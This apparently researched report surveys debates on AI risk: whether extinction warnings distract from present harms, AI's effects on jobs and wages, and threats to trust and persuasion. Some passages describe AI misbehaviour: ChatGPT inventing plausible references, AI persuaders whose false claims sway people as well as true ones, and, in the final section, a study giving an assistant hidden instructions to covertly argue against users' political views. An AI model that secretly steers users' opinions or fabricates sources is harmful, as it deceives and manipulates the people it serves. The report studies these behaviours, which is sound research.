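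A poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, published a month later, found that 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast, 27% thought the speed was about right and 8% thought it was too slow. About three-quarters of Democrats chose "too fast", compared with about half of Republicans. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) also reports that about eight in ten adults considered it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and that about as many wanted the government to protect the workforce. Slightly fewer than half considered competing with China that important. It is hard to say how much Coxon influenced these views, because Americans had already been turning against AI over jobs, power bills and data centres.

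The interviews behind the poll show that the same person can worry about both job loss and extinction, although according to the distraction argument these concerns compete. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, was most afraid of losing his job to self-driving trucks, but he also brought up *The Terminator*, in which machines try to exterminate humanity.

### The argument from present harms

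The best-known early version of this charge came from people whose work the pause letter had cited. The letter's list of supporting research began with "Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper on the dangers of language models. Within days, Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023) disowned the letter in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, complaining that it steered discussion towards imaginary "powerful digital minds" and away from what companies were already doing. They listed the exploitation of workers and theft of data, the spread of synthetic media that reproduce existing oppression, and the concentration of power in a few hands. Margaret Mitchell, one of the four listed authors, called ignoring active harms "a privilege that some of us don't have" in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*.

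Gebru and colleagues also argued that when people describe software as a mind with intentions, they start to blame the software for what it does, although the company that built and sold it made the choices. They wanted laws that require companies to disclose their training data and model designs and hold them accountable for their products' output. They also wanted a say for people harmed by these systems, such as immigrants facing automated border surveillance and workers traumatised by filtering what the models produce. They argued that the AI race was not inevitable, because companies were choosing to run it for profit.

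Gebru and colleagues' claim that the letter addressed none of the ongoing harms was too strong. The letter covered propaganda and job losses, and its recommendations included liability and watermarking, the second of which Gebru and colleagues supported. The Future of Life Institute replied that discrimination, misinformation and concentrated economic power also deserved work, and that it had supported the EU's AI Act and other measures against them. Brauner and Chan (2023), in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, argued that the danger of extinction was no reason to stop discussing present harms. These replies show that someone can care about both, but the critics were complaining about which concern gets the attention, and the letter's most striking sentences were about losing control of civilisation.

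The journal Nature made this complaint in an editorial that June, which the AI Now Institute excerpted in *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*. The editors argued that the image of an all-powerful machine makes countries compete to own it, which attracts investment and weakens the case for regulation. They said this image also lets a narrow group of executives and technologists dominate the conversation. Amba Kak, the institute's director, told the journal that the industry's letters were "drawing boundaries around who counts as an expert".

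In *Big bang, low bar*, the philosopher Huw Price (2024), who had signed the pause letter, argued that *Nature*'s editors had neglected the basic safety rule that the worse a possible failure is, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. NASA's managers aimed for a one-in-100,000 chance of losing a space shuttle, while its engineers put the real chance near one in 100. Commercial airlines have about one serious accident per 10 million flights. Price took that rate as a crude upper limit on acceptable risk to the whole human species, and held that *Nature* could not possibly have had the expertise to judge that the risk from AI was below it.

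Price's argument works well against the editorial's dismissal of existential risk as "fearmongering", but less well against the distraction argument, because a risk can deserve serious attention and still receive more than its share. Price admitted that time and money are finite, and recommended that researchers and regulators deal with near and distant risks together. He also considered the objection that his rule would forbid almost anything, since someone can always imagine a big enough disaster. He replied that the probabilities experts give for an AI disaster are far from tiny, so the rule's force depends on how good those estimates are.

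### The argument's premises

Swoboda and colleagues reconstructed the distraction argument from sources like these. The first premise is that talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates while arguing for self-regulation, leads companies to frame public discussion around future risks, and leads politicians to write laws about future systems. The second premise is that if it has these effects, it distracts from present harms. For each effect, they asked whether it happens, whether talk of existential risk causes it, and whether it would distract anyone.

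Funding for generative AI, which produces text and images, reached $25.2 billion in 2023, nearly eight times the 2022 figure. But Swoboda and colleagues found no evidence that warnings caused the increase, and offered the simpler explanation that ChatGPT caused both the investment and the worry. More investment could also pay for work on present harms. On the second effect, they agreed that executives are prominent but pointed out that academics and civil society groups signed the extinction statement too. Executives have long dominated policy debates in other industries, usually by playing down risks, as tobacco and energy companies did.

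They found little sign that companies steer discussion towards the future. When Google's image generator produced historically inaccurate pictures in February 2024, its chief executive called the results unacceptable and the company took the feature offline. OpenAI whistleblowers alleged that year that the company had used restrictive agreements to stop staff from warning regulators about safety risks, which would mean it was suppressing discussion of those risks rather than promoting it. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, had signed several bills on deepfakes but vetoed one on catastrophic risk. That example is now out of date, because SB 53 became law a year later. That law shows that legislators sometimes act on extreme risks, but not that they neglected present harms to do so.

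Swoboda and colleagues also found the second premise weak, arguing that attention is not a fixed quantity. Internet searches about AI ethics held steady or grew as extinction became a popular subject, and organisations working on AI ethics kept their funding. They acknowledged some real trade-offs. For example, a developer worried about bias might focus on removing prejudice from the training data, which might do nothing to prevent a loss of control. Overall, they judged the argument "largely unsupported".

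That is a fair verdict on the argument as they state it, though they did not prove the opposite. Interest in present harms could have grown, but less than it would have without the talk of extinction. Most of their evidence consists of single examples, and one co-author, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, which wrote the pause letter. Their four effects also leave out the point about responsibility. If talk of digital minds makes courts or voters less inclined to blame companies, it does damage even if it doesn't distract anyone from present harms.

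### An experimental test

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether frightening headlines make people care less about ordinary harms. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people, 9,300 in the United States and 1,500 in Britain. One group read five headlines, with short introductions, about AI's existential risks, a second read five about its immediate risks, a third read five about its benefits, and a fourth read none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the groups' headlines would differ in topic but not in writing quality.

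Participants in the first study then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. Those in the second rated how likely each outcome was within ten years and how large its impact would be. The third study used all three ratings.

The existential headlines slightly raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. If warnings distract people from immediate harms such as bias, misinformation and job losses, the capability ratings for those harms should have fallen. They instead rose by 0.18 in the first study and 0.12 in the third, though the latter increase was not statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for testing multiple hypotheses. Even people who had just read about extinction considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

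One result did suggest distraction. In the second study, people who read the existential headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. The adjusted *p*-value was 0.051, which means that if the headlines had no effect, chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about 5% of the time, almost exactly the usual cut-off. The third study repeated the question and found a rise of 0.11 points, too small to distinguish from zero. Hoes and Gilardi could reasonably conclude that there was no consistent evidence of distraction, but their title makes a stronger claim than the results support.

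The experiments measured what individuals say after reading five headlines, which is very different from following years of news coverage. Participants could also rate every risk highly, whereas a regulator with few inspectors has to choose where to send them. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of how people come to treat chatbots as human, counts the experiments against the simple claim about individuals but treats the effect on funding, expertise and regulators' attention as an open question. That distinction is about right. The review also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential policy agendas leave documented harms in a "visibility gap". The distraction argument is therefore more plausible about institutions than about the public. Testing it for institutions would mean comparing budgets, staff and laws over time, which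 the examples from California and Google only begin to do.

### Who gains from the warnings

Critics also accuse companies of profiting from extinction warnings, which could be true even if the warnings distract nobody. The charge has two versions that are hard to reconcile. Andreessen says "bootleggers" want regulation that shuts out competitors, while Nature's editors thought the warnings help technology firms by weakening the case for regulation. A company might want both, through light rules that it helps to write, but critics need to say which rules they mean and whom those rules would burden. SB 53 is a poor example of Andreessen's version because its heaviest duties fall on large developers, not start-ups.

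The publicity version of the charge is harder to rule out, because a product that might end the world sounds powerful. Hubinger posted his estimate weeks before Anthropic planned to go public at a valuation of perhaps $2 trillion, and Axios reported that many people read the post as either a blunder or "fear marketing". The pause letter had a similar problem. Musk signed it, and the Musk Foundation was a major donor to the institute behind it. Less than four months later, he announced his own AI company, and a pause would have given a newcomer time to catch up.

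But many of the people who issued the warnings had little to sell. Hinton had left Google, Coxon gave up his career in the industry, and many signatories of the extinction statement were professors. Admitting that it has no plan for controlling its future product is also an odd way for a company to advertise. The admission invites the regulation that Nature's editors expected such talk to prevent, which is why Swoboda and colleagues considered it a risky strategy.

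Executives who sign warnings and go on building are harder to defend. They usually answer, as *Pacing the Frontier* does, that each company is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. Stanciuc accepted this and called the situation a trap rather than hypocrisy. It may well be a trap, but the explanation also suits companies that want to continue anyway, and outsiders cannot easily tell which companies are trapped while nobody is offering a limit that binds everyone. How companies behave when a government proposes such a limit will be better evidence. By October 2026 some of their leaders were calling for a slowdown so that regulation could catch up, and President Trump was resisting because he feared that China would gain an advantage.

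Price advised decision-makers to ignore attacks on the motives of people who raise an alarm, unless the motives affect the credibility of the advice. This is good advice for judging whether the danger is real, because the case for it does not depend on trusting the companies. Motives matter more when governments decide how to respond. A legislator who takes Hubinger's warning seriously can still have good reason not to let Anthropic draft the law.

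## Economic risks: jobs, wages and inequality

Job loss is the oldest of the fears that ChatGPT revived. In a New York Times column the week after the chatbot's release, the Nobel laureate economist Paul Krugman (2022) recalled that David Ricardo was explaining how machinery could hurt workers as early as 1821. Krugman found the historical record reassuring for the economy as a whole. American workers had become almost five times as productive since the early postwar years, with no long-term rise in unemployment. Some trades had done much worse. Half a million Americans mined coal in 1948, and most of those jobs disappeared well before demand for coal fell, because strip mining needed far fewer people.

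Earlier machines had mostly replaced physical labor, but ChatGPT could do some of the work of educated people. Krugman let it write a paragraph of his column and thought the result was arguably better than what many humans would have written. He expected no effect on total employment, but warned that some people might lose their jobs or earn far less than they had expected after an expensive education. He did not expect these effects soon. Fortune (2023) quoted him in April as calling ChatGPT "probably an economic story for the 2030s".

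### How automation changes pay

Economists usually analyse automation with the task model, which Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo did most to develop. It treats a job as a bundle of tasks. An accountant, for example, enters figures, checks them and advises clients. When software takes over some tasks, workers lose them, and a smaller share of income goes to wages. Production also becomes cheaper, which leaves people with more to spend and raises demand for the tasks that humans still do. Over time, firms also invent new tasks for people, as they did when the web created work for web designers. What happens to wages depends on the balance, which a simple identity captures:

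average pay = labour's share of income × output per worker

Suppose each worker produces $100,000 a year and labour gets 60% of it, so average pay is $60,000. If automation cuts labour's share to 50%, output per worker must rise by 20% to keep pay the same. A 10% rise leaves average pay at $55,000, and a 30% rise lifts it to $65,000. If new tasks bring labour's share back up to 55%, a 10% rise in output brings average pay to $60,500. Mediocre AI can therefore be worse for wages than excellent AI, because a system barely cheaper than the people it replaces takes over their tasks but adds almost nothing to output.

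Acemoglu and his MIT colleague Simon Johnson feared this kind of automation. In a 2023 interview about their book *Power and Progress*, reproduced in Bocconi University's *The releasing of ChatGPT will be remembered*, Acemoglu called ChatGPT's release "one of the most irresponsible acts of the 21st century". They thought American companies were fixated on replacing workers when they could be building tools that make workers more useful.

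Other economists were more hopeful, and Project Syndicate's *The AI Apocalypse?* collects several of their arguments. Jim O'Neill, a former chairman of Goldman Sachs Asset Management, doubted warnings that AI threatens millions of well-paid jobs and thought it might be just what ageing societies with shrinking workforces need. Michael Strain of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, expected AI to raise human welfare as earlier general-purpose technologies had. Mariana Mazzucato and Gabriela Ramos accepted that AI could serve the common good but warned that it could also create new inequalities and widen old ones. They wanted governments to shape its development as well as limit its harms.

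Economists still disagree about whether governments can steer AI towards complementing people. In July 2026 Acemoglu signed a statement urging policymakers to do so. He argued that the pursuit of AGI is in practice an agenda for pushing people out of meaningful work. John Cochrane of Stanford's Hoover Institution replied that he was glad nobody had steered the steam engine, and that the people who steered nuclear power had destroyed it, according to Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026). In the task model's terms, Acemoglu thinks policy can influence how many new tasks appear, while Cochrane thinks officials know too little to try.

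### What "exposed" means

Public debate about AI and jobs drew its numbers from two estimates published in March 2023. Tyna Eloundou and colleagues, at OpenAI and the University of Pennsylvania, assessed the tasks that a US government database lists for each occupation. They counted a task as exposed if a language model, or software built on one, could at least halve the time it takes with no loss of quality. They estimated that about 80% of American workers had at least a tenth of their tasks exposed, and about 19% had at least half exposed. The bank Goldman Sachs estimated that the equivalent of 300 million full-time jobs worldwide were exposed to automation. Headline writers often presented this as a forecast of 300 million lost jobs, although the bank expected AI to assist in most exposed jobs and to raise world output by 7% over ten years.

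Exposure measures how much time the technology could save, not whether an employer will buy the software, whether the law allows its use, or whether the time saved means fewer workers. Suppose AI makes programmers twice as fast and the price of software halves. If customers then buy one and a half times as much software, firms need 25% fewer programmers. If customers buy three times as much, firms need 50% more. Coal mining followed the first pattern. Radiology has followed the second so far, according to the economist Ilian Mihov, interviewed in *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？* (冯, 2026). Hospitals now want more radiologists because each can handle more scans, even though people had predicted that AI would make radiologists useless.

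### Acemoglu's estimate of the gains

In 2024 Acemoglu used exposure ratings to estimate how much AI would add to the economy in ten years. He concluded that "it is difficult to arrive at very large macroeconomic gains", in a passage quoted by Wells (2026), in *Will AI Investments Pay Off?* His main calculation multiplies two numbers:

productivity gain ≈ share of tasks affected × average cost saving on those tasks

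To estimate the share of tasks that firms would automate, Acemoglu started with the roughly 20% that Eloundou and colleagues' ratings marked as exposed to AI. He assumed that automating only 23% of these would be profitable within the decade, a figure from a study of computer vision, which left 4.6% of all tasks. To estimate the saving on those tasks, he averaged two early experiments, in which AI cut labour costs by about 27%, and scaled this down to 14.4% because wages are only about half the cost of a task. Multiplying 4.6% by 14.4% gives about 0.66% more output from the same labour and equipment after ten years. Acemoglu then lowered this to about 0.53%, arguing that the experiments had used tasks that are unusually easy for AI to learn.

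The formula makes it easy to see what a different answer would require:

| Share of tasks affected | Saving of 14.4% | Saving of 30% | Saving of 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.6% | 0.7% | 1.4% | 2.3% |
| 20% | 2.9% | 6% | 10% |
| 40% | 5.8% | 12% | 20% |

The values in the bottom right of the table are rough because the formula is an approximation for small changes. The formula also leaves out entirely new products and any speedup in scientific research, which optimists consider the main benefit.

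Acemoglu's figure for the share of tasks now looks weaker than his figure for the saving per task. The ratings date from early 2023, before models could work unaided for hours. The 23% came from image-recognition systems that a firm typically had to build for each use, whereas one language model serves thousands of uses. Costs have also fallen. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Federal Reserve economists, cites an estimate that better algorithms alone make models three times more efficient each year. The saving per task may also be too low, since the early experiments measured people working with a chatbot, and a system that completes the whole task can save much more.

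Firms have adopted AI more slowly than the models have improved. Carollo and colleagues found that most firms use AI lightly or not at all. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) surveyed American executives for *AI, Productivity, and Work* and called adoption "widespread but shallow". So Acemoglu's inputs are too low for what AI can do in 2026, but it is less clear that they are too low for what firms will have done with it by 2034.

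### Young workers in exposed jobs

Payroll records give the most detailed evidence on what has happened to jobs so far. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used anonymised data from ADP, which runs payrolls for American employers. Their main sample covers between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers a month, at firms that stayed in the data from January 2021 to June 2026. They ranked occupations by Eloundou and colleagues' exposure ratings, split them into five groups, and tracked the number of workers in each from November 2022, when ChatGPT came out.

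They found no sign of widespread job losses across the economy. But among people aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI, while it grew by about 10% in the other three. Young people's employment in the exposed jobs was therefore 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the other jobs (0.89 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 0.81), compared with 15% lower a year earlier. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap, and employment in the exposed jobs rose by about 10% for those aged 35 to 49.

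Employers mostly hired fewer beginners and did not dismiss more of them. The falls in employment were concentrated in occupations where people tend to have Anthropic's model Claude do whole tasks, and did not appear where people mostly use it for help. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that language models are good at knowledge people have written down, which is most of what a new graduate has to offer, and worse at what people learn through years of practice.

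The best alternative explanation is that something other than AI is hurting young graduates. Exposed jobs are disproportionately graduate jobs, so any such harm would look like an effect of AI. Employment of young workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell by about 18 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth. Adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation halved the difference to 9 points. Also adjusting for interest rates and remote work reduced it to 8, with a margin of error that includes zero. But if AI replaces the kind of knowledge that universities teach, adjusting for education removes part of AI's effect. The payroll data cannot distinguish between these explanations.

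Interest rates are a less convincing explanation. Adjusting for them alone barely changed the result, and the gap between exposed and less exposed jobs kept widening long after rates had peaked. But the gap was already widening during the pandemic, before ChatGPT existed, and it is larger in the ADP sample than in national surveys. Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their results descriptive and do not claim to have measured AI's effect.

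Other researchers disagree about how much weight to give such results. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite government records that show a similar pattern by age and industry, and a study of California that found suggestive signs of higher layoffs among exposed graduates. Brookings, an American think tank, concluded in a review that the evidence was inconclusive and that claims of harm to particular groups were premature. Carollo and colleagues thought that AI was having some effect on people early in their careers, and that most of the transition was probably still to come. AI seems likely to have made a first office job harder to get, but the size of the effect is very uncertain.

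### Amodei's warning

Dario Amodei of Anthropic made the most alarming prominent forecast, saying in May 2025 that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong* (Lichtenberg, 2026) traces how Amodei's position has changed since. In January 2026 he called AI a "general labor substitute for humans". In May 2026 he was more hopeful, suggesting that if AI does 90% of a job, the person can do ten times as much of the remaining 10%. By June he argued that large and lasting job losses might be intrinsic to the technology, and called for wage insurance and a universal basic income.

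Anthropic's head of economics, Peter McCrory, published very different findings in July. He saw no significant effect of AI on the American labour market, and unemployment had not risen more among workers whose tasks people often automate with Claude than among other workers. He did not expect AI to raise unemployment noticeably within a year. He argued that this was because AI's abilities are uneven. No occupation in the government's database has all its tasks handled by Claude, and complicated work still needs someone to direct the system and catch its mistakes.

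The two findings are compatible, because McCrory's comparison could easily miss the problem that Brynjolfsson and colleagues found. The statistics do not count a graduate who never gets a first job as a programmer as an unemployed programmer, so a fall in hiring can leave unemployment among programmers unchanged.

US unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026, a year and a half after Amodei's warning. For it to reach the bottom of his range, roughly ten million more Americans would have to be out of work. Employment among the youngest workers in exposed jobs has fallen by about a tenth, far less than the half he warned of. The early part of his one-to-five-year window has passed without the shock, but the window runs until May 2030, so it is too soon to call the forecast wrong.

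The November figures also show why a low unemployment rate can mislead. *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* (Rainey, 2026) reports that employers cut 6,000 jobs when analysts had expected about 90,000 new ones, and that unemployment fell only because people left the workforce. Hourly pay had risen by 3% in a year and prices by 3.7%, so the average worker could buy less. One economist still called the report "awesomely strong", arguing that nearly everyone who wants a job has one. None of this points clearly to AI, but the workforce had shrunk by a million in a year, and O'Neill expected AI to be useful in that situation.

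### Growth and productivity so far

In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026), Jason Furman, a former chief economic adviser to President Obama, put spending on data centres and their equipment at about $840 billion a year, or 2.5% of American GDP. When he ran the part of that spending above its earlier trend through the Federal Reserve's model of the economy, it raised GDP by only about 0.3%, mainly because about three-quarters of the spending goes on imports, which add nothing to American output. The stock market boom brought the total to 0.6% and lowered unemployment by about 0.3 percentage points. The simulation includes the effects of building and financing AI, but not any gains from using it.

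Furman called the signs of higher productivity "debatable and not large". In July he had told 冯 that AI might have added about half a percentage point in total to labour productivity since 2019. That is a rough judgement, and labour productivity is a broader measure than the one Acemoglu used. But if it is close to right, AI has already produced about three-quarters of the gain that Acemoglu's main calculation allowed for over a whole decade. Furman expects productivity growth to rise from about 1.5% a year to about 2.5%, and dismisses the 10% some in Silicon Valley hope for.

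Erik Brynjolfsson is more optimistic. He argues that productivity follows a J-curve, in which firms gain little while they learn to use a new technology and benefit later. Ma (2026), in *One of Stanford's original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun*, reported his view that American productivity growth had roughly doubled in 2025 as these benefits began to arrive. Gains from AI may be coming, but they are hard to find in the national figures. Carollo and colleagues think the recent improvement mostly reflects causes older than generative AI. Cakir Melek and Miller (2026), in *A New U.S. Productivity Chapter?*, traced most of it to a few industries and found that AI adoption explained little of the change. Mihov calculated that in 2026 the same workers with the same equipment were producing slightly less than before.

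### How severe the harm could become

In September 2026 Anthropic's economists modelled what faster AI progress would mean for the United States by 2030. In the extreme scenario of Jones, Sacher and colleagues (2026), AI does almost half of today's cognitive work and the economy grows by 15% a year. *How AI might reshape the economy* (Brown, 2026) reports that unemployment reaches nearly 12% in this scenario. *程序员转行电工？* (葛, 2026) gives the division of income, which can be used with the identity above to work out who gains. The last two columns are based on the assumption that, without AI, labour would have kept its present 60% share of income.

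| Scenario for 2030 | GDP compared with no AI | Labour's share | Total pay compared with no AI | Income of capital owners compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modest | +1.6% | 59.4% | +0.6% | +3% |
| Substantial | +8.3% | 56.1% | +1% | +19% |
| Extreme | +32.4% | 45.2% | about 0% | +81% |

Workers as a group hardly gain in any scenario, and in the extreme scenario nearly all the extra income goes to people who own shares, property and machines. Inequality among workers could still shrink, because in the substantial scenario knowledge workers' pay stagnates while electricians and nurses earn more. The gap that Mazzucato and Ramos feared would then open mainly between workers and owners.

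Even the extreme scenario would not count as a catastrophe under most of the definitions given earlier. The 2022 forecasting tournament counted deaths, and California's SB 53 also covers injuries and property damage, but mass unemployment involves none of these. The scenario would not match Bostrom and Cirkovic's example of a $10 trillion loss either, because total output rises. Furman estimates that a crash in AI shares that wiped out the whole boom would cost about 0.6% of American GDP, or roughly $200 billion a year, though he warns that his figures come from one model.

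Grey and Segerie's threshold, about 820 million people affected, is the exception. Unemployment of 12% among the world's roughly 3.7 billion workers would leave about 440 million people out of work, and including the families who depend on them could bring the total above the threshold. That would require the rest of the world to follow the American scenario, which is doubtful for countries where few people work in offices.

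A disaster of this kind would also be unusually easy to pay for, because in the extreme scenario AI adds about $11 trillion a year to the American economy. A tenth of that, shared among about 20 million unemployed people, comes to more than $50,000 each a year. Money would not replace the status and purpose that many people get from work, but nobody would need to go hungry. A government that got the policy wrong could change it at the next election.

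The harm would be existential only if it were drastic and irreversible. AI would first have to do nearly all work, including physical work. Jones and colleagues leave robots out of their model, so displaced programmers in it can still become electricians. The owners of the machines would then have to keep the gains, and everyone else would have to lose the power to make them share. That could happen if people whose labour nobody needs also lose their political influence, which employment statistics would not measure.

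## Social and political risks: trust, persuasion and concentrated power

Ordinary people's political influence depends partly on being needed at work, but also on being able to find out what is true, make up their own minds and get rid of bad rulers. In the first half of 2023, a historian, a philosopher, a billionaire investor and a former US secretary of state all warned that programs like ChatGPT could weaken these abilities. Researchers have since tested some of their fears.

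### Trust in words and pictures

The historian Yuval Noah Harari and two critics of the technology industry, Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin, argued in a New York Times essay in March that AI had become dangerous by mastering language, which they called "the operating system of civilization". They asked what it would mean for people if a non-human intelligence shaped a large share of the stories, images, laws and policies they encounter. Mollman (2023), in *A.I. is ‘seizing the master key of civilization’*, reported that they saw social media as humanity's first contact with AI, and believed humanity had lost. They blamed the software behind social media feeds for dividing Americans so badly that the country could no longer agree on who had won elections. That software only chose among posts that people had written and, unlike GPT-4, could not write them itself.

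The comparison with social media is weaker than it sounds, because researchers still argue about how much of the division social media caused, and Americans disputed who had won the 2000 election before any of the big platforms existed. Harari and his co-authors wanted world leaders to give institutions time to adapt, but they proposed no particular law.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett was more worried about impersonation. In an Atlantic essay quoted in Daily Nous' *Dennett on AI*, he described AI systems that pass for human online as "counterfeit people" and the most dangerous artefacts in history. Forged money harms even people who never handle it, because everyone has to start checking real notes. Dennett argued that counterfeit people would damage trust between people in the same way, even if people learned to expose the fakes. He warned that counterfeit people might play on voters' fears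 until voters accepted policies that left them open to more manipulation, or that voters might stop paying attention. He wanted something like the EURion constellation, a pattern on banknotes that copying machines recognise, with "horrific penalties" for anyone who disabled it. He also wanted developers to be liable for misuse of their products.

Some philosophers who commented on Daily Nous thought Dennett had contradicted himself. He had argued for decades that a system has beliefs to the extent that treating it as having them helps to predict what it does, and this often works with chatbots. The commenters asked what could then be counterfeit about a chatbot. The best reply was that Dennett never equated having beliefs with being a person. A chatbot could pass his test for beliefs and still mislead people into thinking it was human, which is what he wanted to ban.

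The 2024 elections were an early test of these fears. Soros (2023) predicted in *Can Democracy Survive the Polycrisis?* that AI's role in the American election, and probably a British one, was "unlikely to be anything but dangerous", because AI was so good at producing disinformation and fake videos. In January 2024 thousands of voters in New Hampshire received phone calls in which an AI imitation of Joe Biden's voice told them not to vote in the primary. But Meta reported that AI content made up less than 1% of the misinformation its fact-checkers identified around that year's major elections. Researchers at the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, counted 16 viral fakes during the British campaign.

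Meta has an interest in reassuring people, and counts of viral posts miss whatever circulates in private messages. They also don't measure whether people now distrust genuine videos, which was Dennett's main concern. Still, 2024 went much better than Soros feared. Strain, in *Artificial intelligence, like previous technological advances, will improve human welfare*, was not very worried about fakes because he expected companies to profit from selling reliable tools for authenticating videos. He was closer to right about the outcome, though the counts don't show that such tools contributed to it.

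In *ChatGPT Heralds an Intellectual Revolution*, published in The Wall Street Journal in February 2023, Henry Kissinger, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the computer scientist Daniel Huttenlocher worried about the trust people place in ChatGPT's answers. They argued that Enlightenment science advanced by steps anyone could test and teach, so knowledge and understanding grew together, whereas ChatGPT gives fluent answers without showing where they came from. When they asked it for six references on Kissinger's thoughts about technology, one title was real but had the wrong date, and the rest were convincing inventions. They expected people to believe such answers anyway because of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output over one's own judgement. Doctors might stop questioning diagnostic software, and future leaders might learn strategy from programs they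 could not challenge.

Many chatbots now search the web and show their sources, which deals with part of the complaint, but people still seem bad at noticing errors. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports on people who discussed politics by text message with an AI system or a human. The share of a partner's claims that were false had almost no relation to whether people felt that the partner had "lied or made things up" (a correlation of 0.05, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect match). The correlation covers human partners too, so the weakness isn't specific to conversations with AI, but a machine can exploit it in millions of conversations at once.

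The same paper cites evidence that labelling messages as AI-generated does not make them less persuasive. This counts against Dennett's proposal, because a watermark helps only if people care that they are talking to a machine.

### Attachment to AI companions

Some people know that a chatbot is a machine and grow attached to it anyway. In November 2026 the polling company Gallup published an online survey of about 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reports that 68% had asked AI for advice and 33% had used it as a companion. A survey in 11 countries by Young Life, a Christian youth organisation, found that more than a third of young people had an AI companion, and that most of those who did found it easier to confide in than some of their friends or relatives (Crossmap News, *Global study finds a third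 of young people have an AI companion*, 2026). Elon University's *Imagining the Digital Future Center reports on ‘The Rise of AI Companions’* (2026) found that 27% of American adult internet users have significant emotional or social ties to AI.

In the Gallup survey, people who used AI as a friend reported more loneliness. Lonely people may turn to chatbots, chatbots may make people lonelier, or something else, such as moving to a new town, may cause both. A survey taken at one moment cannot show which explanation is right, and Gallup did not claim that its survey could.

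AI has not replaced friends for most young people, since about 93% had at least one strong in-person friendship. In most countries, users were more likely to rate their AI companionship as middling than as good or bad, although almost half of Australians with AI friends rated it highly, compared with 12% of Poles with AI friends. A minority may be worse off than these averages suggest. Young people with online-only friends were more likely to use AI for company. Unlike better in-person friendships, better online-only friendships were not associated with less loneliness.

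### Persuasion in experiments

Dennett assumed that a machine able to talk like a person could also persuade people. Hackenburg and colleagues tested this by comparing AI systems with skilled human persuaders in four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In most of them, a participant rated a position on British policy from 0 to 100, exchanged messages for about 14 minutes with an AI system or a person who argued for it, and then rated the position again. A control group chatted with ChatGPT about a non-political topic.

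To compare the AI systems with strong human persuaders, the researchers ran a tournament among 1,154 members of the public and kept roughly the best tenth. They also hired 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, let them choose the issues, paid them for about eight hours of research and offered a top prize of £1,000. The AI systems moved people about 13 points towards the position the systems argued for, more than any group of humans did.

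| Human persuaders | Average shift, in points | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Best performers in the tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coaching had 43 of the debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and look at what it would have written at any point in their past conversations. They then made 54% more factual claims per conversation, but their results improved so little that the change could have been due to chance.

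The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. Its messages averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The limits also cut its checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in how persuasive each group was. False claims were about as persuasive as true ones.

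This explanation is plausible but not certain, because the limits changed length, speed and the number of claims at once. If it is right, the lead may shrink in spoken conversation, where a machine has to talk slowly enough for people to follow.

People can change their opinion on a slider without giving anything up, so the fourth experiment used real money. After talking to Claude or to one of 18 canvassers, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity. Compared with the control group, the canvassers raised the average donation by about 7 pence and Claude raised it by about 21 pence.

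Most of the effect on opinions wore off. When the researchers questioned 2,782 participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. The effect on donations had vanished after about four and a half months. Even a short-lived effect from a single conversation could still influence votes if the conversation took place just before an election.

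### Persuasion in ordinary use

The people in these experiments had agreed to take part in a political argument for pay. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested what happens when people have not asked for one. They built a general-purpose assistant, recruited registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota, and gave them four weeks to get used to it. They then randomly assigned 3,160 of them to use the assistant for eight more weeks either with or without hidden instructions. The instructions told it to argue against the user's own view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever it could do so naturally. At the end, some participants had one conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view, as in the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues.

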